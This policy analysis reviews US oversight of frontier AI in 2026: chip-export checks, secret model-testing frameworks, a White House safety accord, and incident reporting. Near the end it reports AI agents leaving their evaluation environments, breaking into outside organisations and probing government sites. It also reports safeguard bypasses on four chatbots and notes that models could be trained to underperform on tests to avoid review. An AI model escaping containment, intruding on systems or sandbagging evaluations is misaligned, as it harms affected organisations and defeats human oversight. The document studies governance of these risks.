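It is also hard to tell whether a security measure works, because the attacks it prevents never happen. But officials can check intermediate steps, such as whether approved buyers still have their chips. If 1% of the chips had gone missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for China, so 1% would be almost 8,800. Real inspections would be harder, because many chips sit together in each server and a buyer could refuse to let inspectors in. But a refusal would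 give Commerce a reason to stop approving sales to that buyer.

### The three American cases

| Question | Chip sales to China | Pentagon designation of Anthropic | June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific threat? | Yes: China's developers and armed forces gain computing power | Partly: the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off, which left a general distrust of the company | Not shown: the letter to Anthropic gave no reason |
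| Competent examination? | Partly: specialists worked out the conditions, but Trump had already decided to sell | No: the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote the assessment after Hegseth had announced the result | Partly: officials say they consulted the NSA, but they had about a day and published no results |
| Fit, and equal treatment? | Partly: Nvidia and AMD got similar approvals, but Chinese developers could rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026 | No: the technical risk that remained applied to any developer's model | Doubtful: in Anthropic's tests, other public models could do what Amazon had shown |
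| Check afterwards? | Late: Commerce restricted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it | Partly: the Pentagon audited its Anthropic software and did not claim to have found sabotage | Yes, though unpublished: the NSA and CAISI rejected the first repair |

The chip decision involved the clearest threat and had the weakest follow-up. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times investigation that found Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Reviewers either missed those ties or accepted them, and only internal records could show which. Nvidia has since said that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which is useful but leaves the company to check its own customers.

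The GAO's tests help to judge the June order. Investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots in less than 12 hours each. If officials withdrew every model whose safeguards could be bypassed, they would have to withdraw all four. This supports Anthropic's argument that no developer has perfect safeguards. The tests do not show whether the bypass of Fable 5 was more serious, because their scenarios involved an explosive device and an attack on the power grid, not software flaws. The GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms.

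### What the administration and the companies built afterwards

After the June order, officials and companies set up or changed several arrangements that might do better next time.

| Arrangement | Who designed it | Does it bind companies? | Is testing independent of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for testing new models | The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security | No, though officials have pressed companies to limit releases | Yes, but the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities |
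| Scale for judging bypasses | Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners | No | No |
| CAISI evaluations | The Commerce Department, by agreement with developers | Only as far as a developer agrees | Yes, but developers control access to unreleased models |
| White House Accord | The White House and six companies | No | Partly: outside auditors, but none that the government appoints |
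| Super Intelligence Force | President Trump | No | No testing role announced |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | The commission | Yes: it can demand documents | No testing role announced |

### The unpublished testing framework

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation of the first version of the testing order in May to an overnight campaign by David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop the kind of model the order was meant to cover. Trump said publicly that he cancelled it because he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China.

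Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a new model, compared with 30 in the order Trump signed in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, one early draft would have made the review mandatory. The executives' campaign may have contributed to these changes, but officials had been arguing among themselves about the same points for months. Thirty days is probably enough to run a prepared benchmark of hacking skills, but it may not be enough to design new tests for an unexpected ability.

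Officials finished the detailed framework in August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all the useful content blacked out. The government then reached an agreement with the nonprofit but declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

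There are good reasons to hide the test questions. Developers could train their models to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score would spare them a review, and an enemy could learn which abilities worry the NSA. These reasons don't apply to the rules about how long a review lasts, who decides and how a developer can object. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have already read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. The secrecy therefore shuts out critics and small competitors more than the companies whose models officials will test. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

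The framework also lets officials give out early access to powerful models, which is valuable to a security firm or a bank. Mondaq notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration.

It is unclear whether the framework is voluntary in practice. In June, before it existed, the administration pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, told Politico that officials had not hired the experts they needed, and he called the process "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The August framework may have fixed some of this, but outsiders cannot tell because of its secrecy.

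### CAISI and the scale for bypasses

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their models before release, with CAISI in charge of the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A month later, Trump's testing order gave the main role to the NSA instead.

The NSA has more money and more hacking experience than CAISI. But CAISI used to be able to publish its findings, and its work covered more than cyberattacks. It would be a natural place to test whether a model helps with biological weapons or evades its developer's control. However, CAISI no longer publishes its safety reports, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that its officials were recently asked to answer informally to a White House office.

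Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The centre's staff would still be independent of the companies, but they could find it harder to tell the president's advisers that a threat was exaggerated, or that a company the advisers liked had a dangerous model.

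Investigators can bypass the safeguards on every major chatbot, so officials need to know how much harm each bypass makes possible. Anthropic's proposed scale would help them judge this. Its criteria are sensible, and they would have focused the June argument on what Amazon's method added to existing tools. However, a company's staff would have an incentive to give low scores to bypasses of its models. CAISI or the GAO could score the same bypasses separately, and a large difference would show which scores need a closer look.

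### The White House Accord of 29 September

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name Trump prefers for AI. Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
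- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord's main strength is that board members who have received an auditor's warning cannot later claim ignorance. The promise to prevent unintended hacking is also fairly specific and responds to real incidents.

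But the outside audit, the most important layer for an independent check, is also the vaguest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government appoints no auditor and that the Accord sets no common testing method. The companies will develop standards themselves in regular meetings. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that they do not have to publish the results. The Associated Press notes that an AI company can limit what an evaluator sees or stop using that evaluator. Illinois's audit law is stricter about auditors' independence.

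Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, although both build models. None of the four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

The Accord may have some legal effect despite this. If a company publicly promised audits and never commissioned them, the FTC might treat that as a deceptive practice. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense" to write these steps into law later. If Congress did so, the Accord would have been a useful trial of them. But companies could also cite the Accord as a reason not to pass a law.

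### The Super Intelligence Force and the Federal Trade Commission

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force must report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards, and recommend better ways to respond, including by using existing government powers.

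Those existing powers include the export controls and supply-chain designations that officials used against Anthropic, so the review could produce the missing rules for using them. But some members would be judging their own conduct. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic, is one of the Force's leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who received Amazon's warning in June, is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

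AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton has no background in the technology industry. This makes him less likely than Sacks to favour a company he has invested in or worked for, but more dependent on others' technical judgement. He also has relevant experience. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says he helped set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during his tenure. He told The Wall Street Journal that being first in AI would help America to deal with the risks. Being first may help with the risks of competition with China, but it does little about an American model that escapes its developer's control.

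FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Force. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Kommersant's Russian summary of an Axios report links the investigation to the potential dangers of the companies' products. Because the investigation covers the whole industry, the FTC can compare companies' internal records with their public safety claims and with one another's records. It can also compel answers, which none of the other arrangements can do. But the laws it enforces concern consumer protection and competition, so even a successful case would not establish whether a model threatens national security.

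Ferguson's two roles are also in tension. The Force works with AI companies to keep America ahead, while his agency investigates some of the same companies. PYMNTS reported that in June the Supreme Court backed Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner, so Ferguson has reason to fear losing his job if he displeases the president. A company that wants the investigation closed could now raise the matter with several people in the White House.

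### Late reports of incidents

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September.

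Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, but the agencies needed to know which had happened. Kommersant reports a complaint in Washington that Anthropic had also withheld information about incidents affecting government sites, but gives no dates and no reply from the company. The published dates are mostly those of public announcements, and either company may have told an agency privately beforehand.

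The companies' public responses deal more with preventing another incident than with the delay in telling officials. OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both measures disrupted the companies' own work, but neither explains the delay.

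Some delay is innocent, because a developer running thousands of agents may not notice that one has left its test environment. But according to PYMNTS's article on the Accord, some of the organisations the agents targeted never noticed either, so the developer may be the only one able to report the incident. An agency that hears months later may find that somebody has already deleted the traces, and it may have left the same weakness open in the meantime.

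Officials have given companies reasons to keep quiet, so they can hardly expect prompt reports of every incident. Amazon's report about Fable 5 led to a worldwide shutdown, and an honest account of a runaway agent could become evidence for the FTC. According to Kommersant, politicians also advised AI executives to "do and say less" because the executives' warnings alarmed voters.

Congress has not required developers to report such incidents, though the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both would. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would not be enough, since a company that looked less carefully would find fewer incidents to report. The law could instead count the deadline from the first evidence that an agent had touched a system its developer did not own, and require developers to keep and check records of what their agents do. Reports could go first to the affected agency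 and to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, which can help repair the damage.

Aviation offers a model for the penalties. American pilots who report an unintentional breach of flight rules to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid punishment for it. Congress could similarly protect AI developers who report promptly, and it could punish concealment heavily. Officials should still be able to suspend a dangerous agent, and the protection should not cover a developer that ignored earlier warnings.
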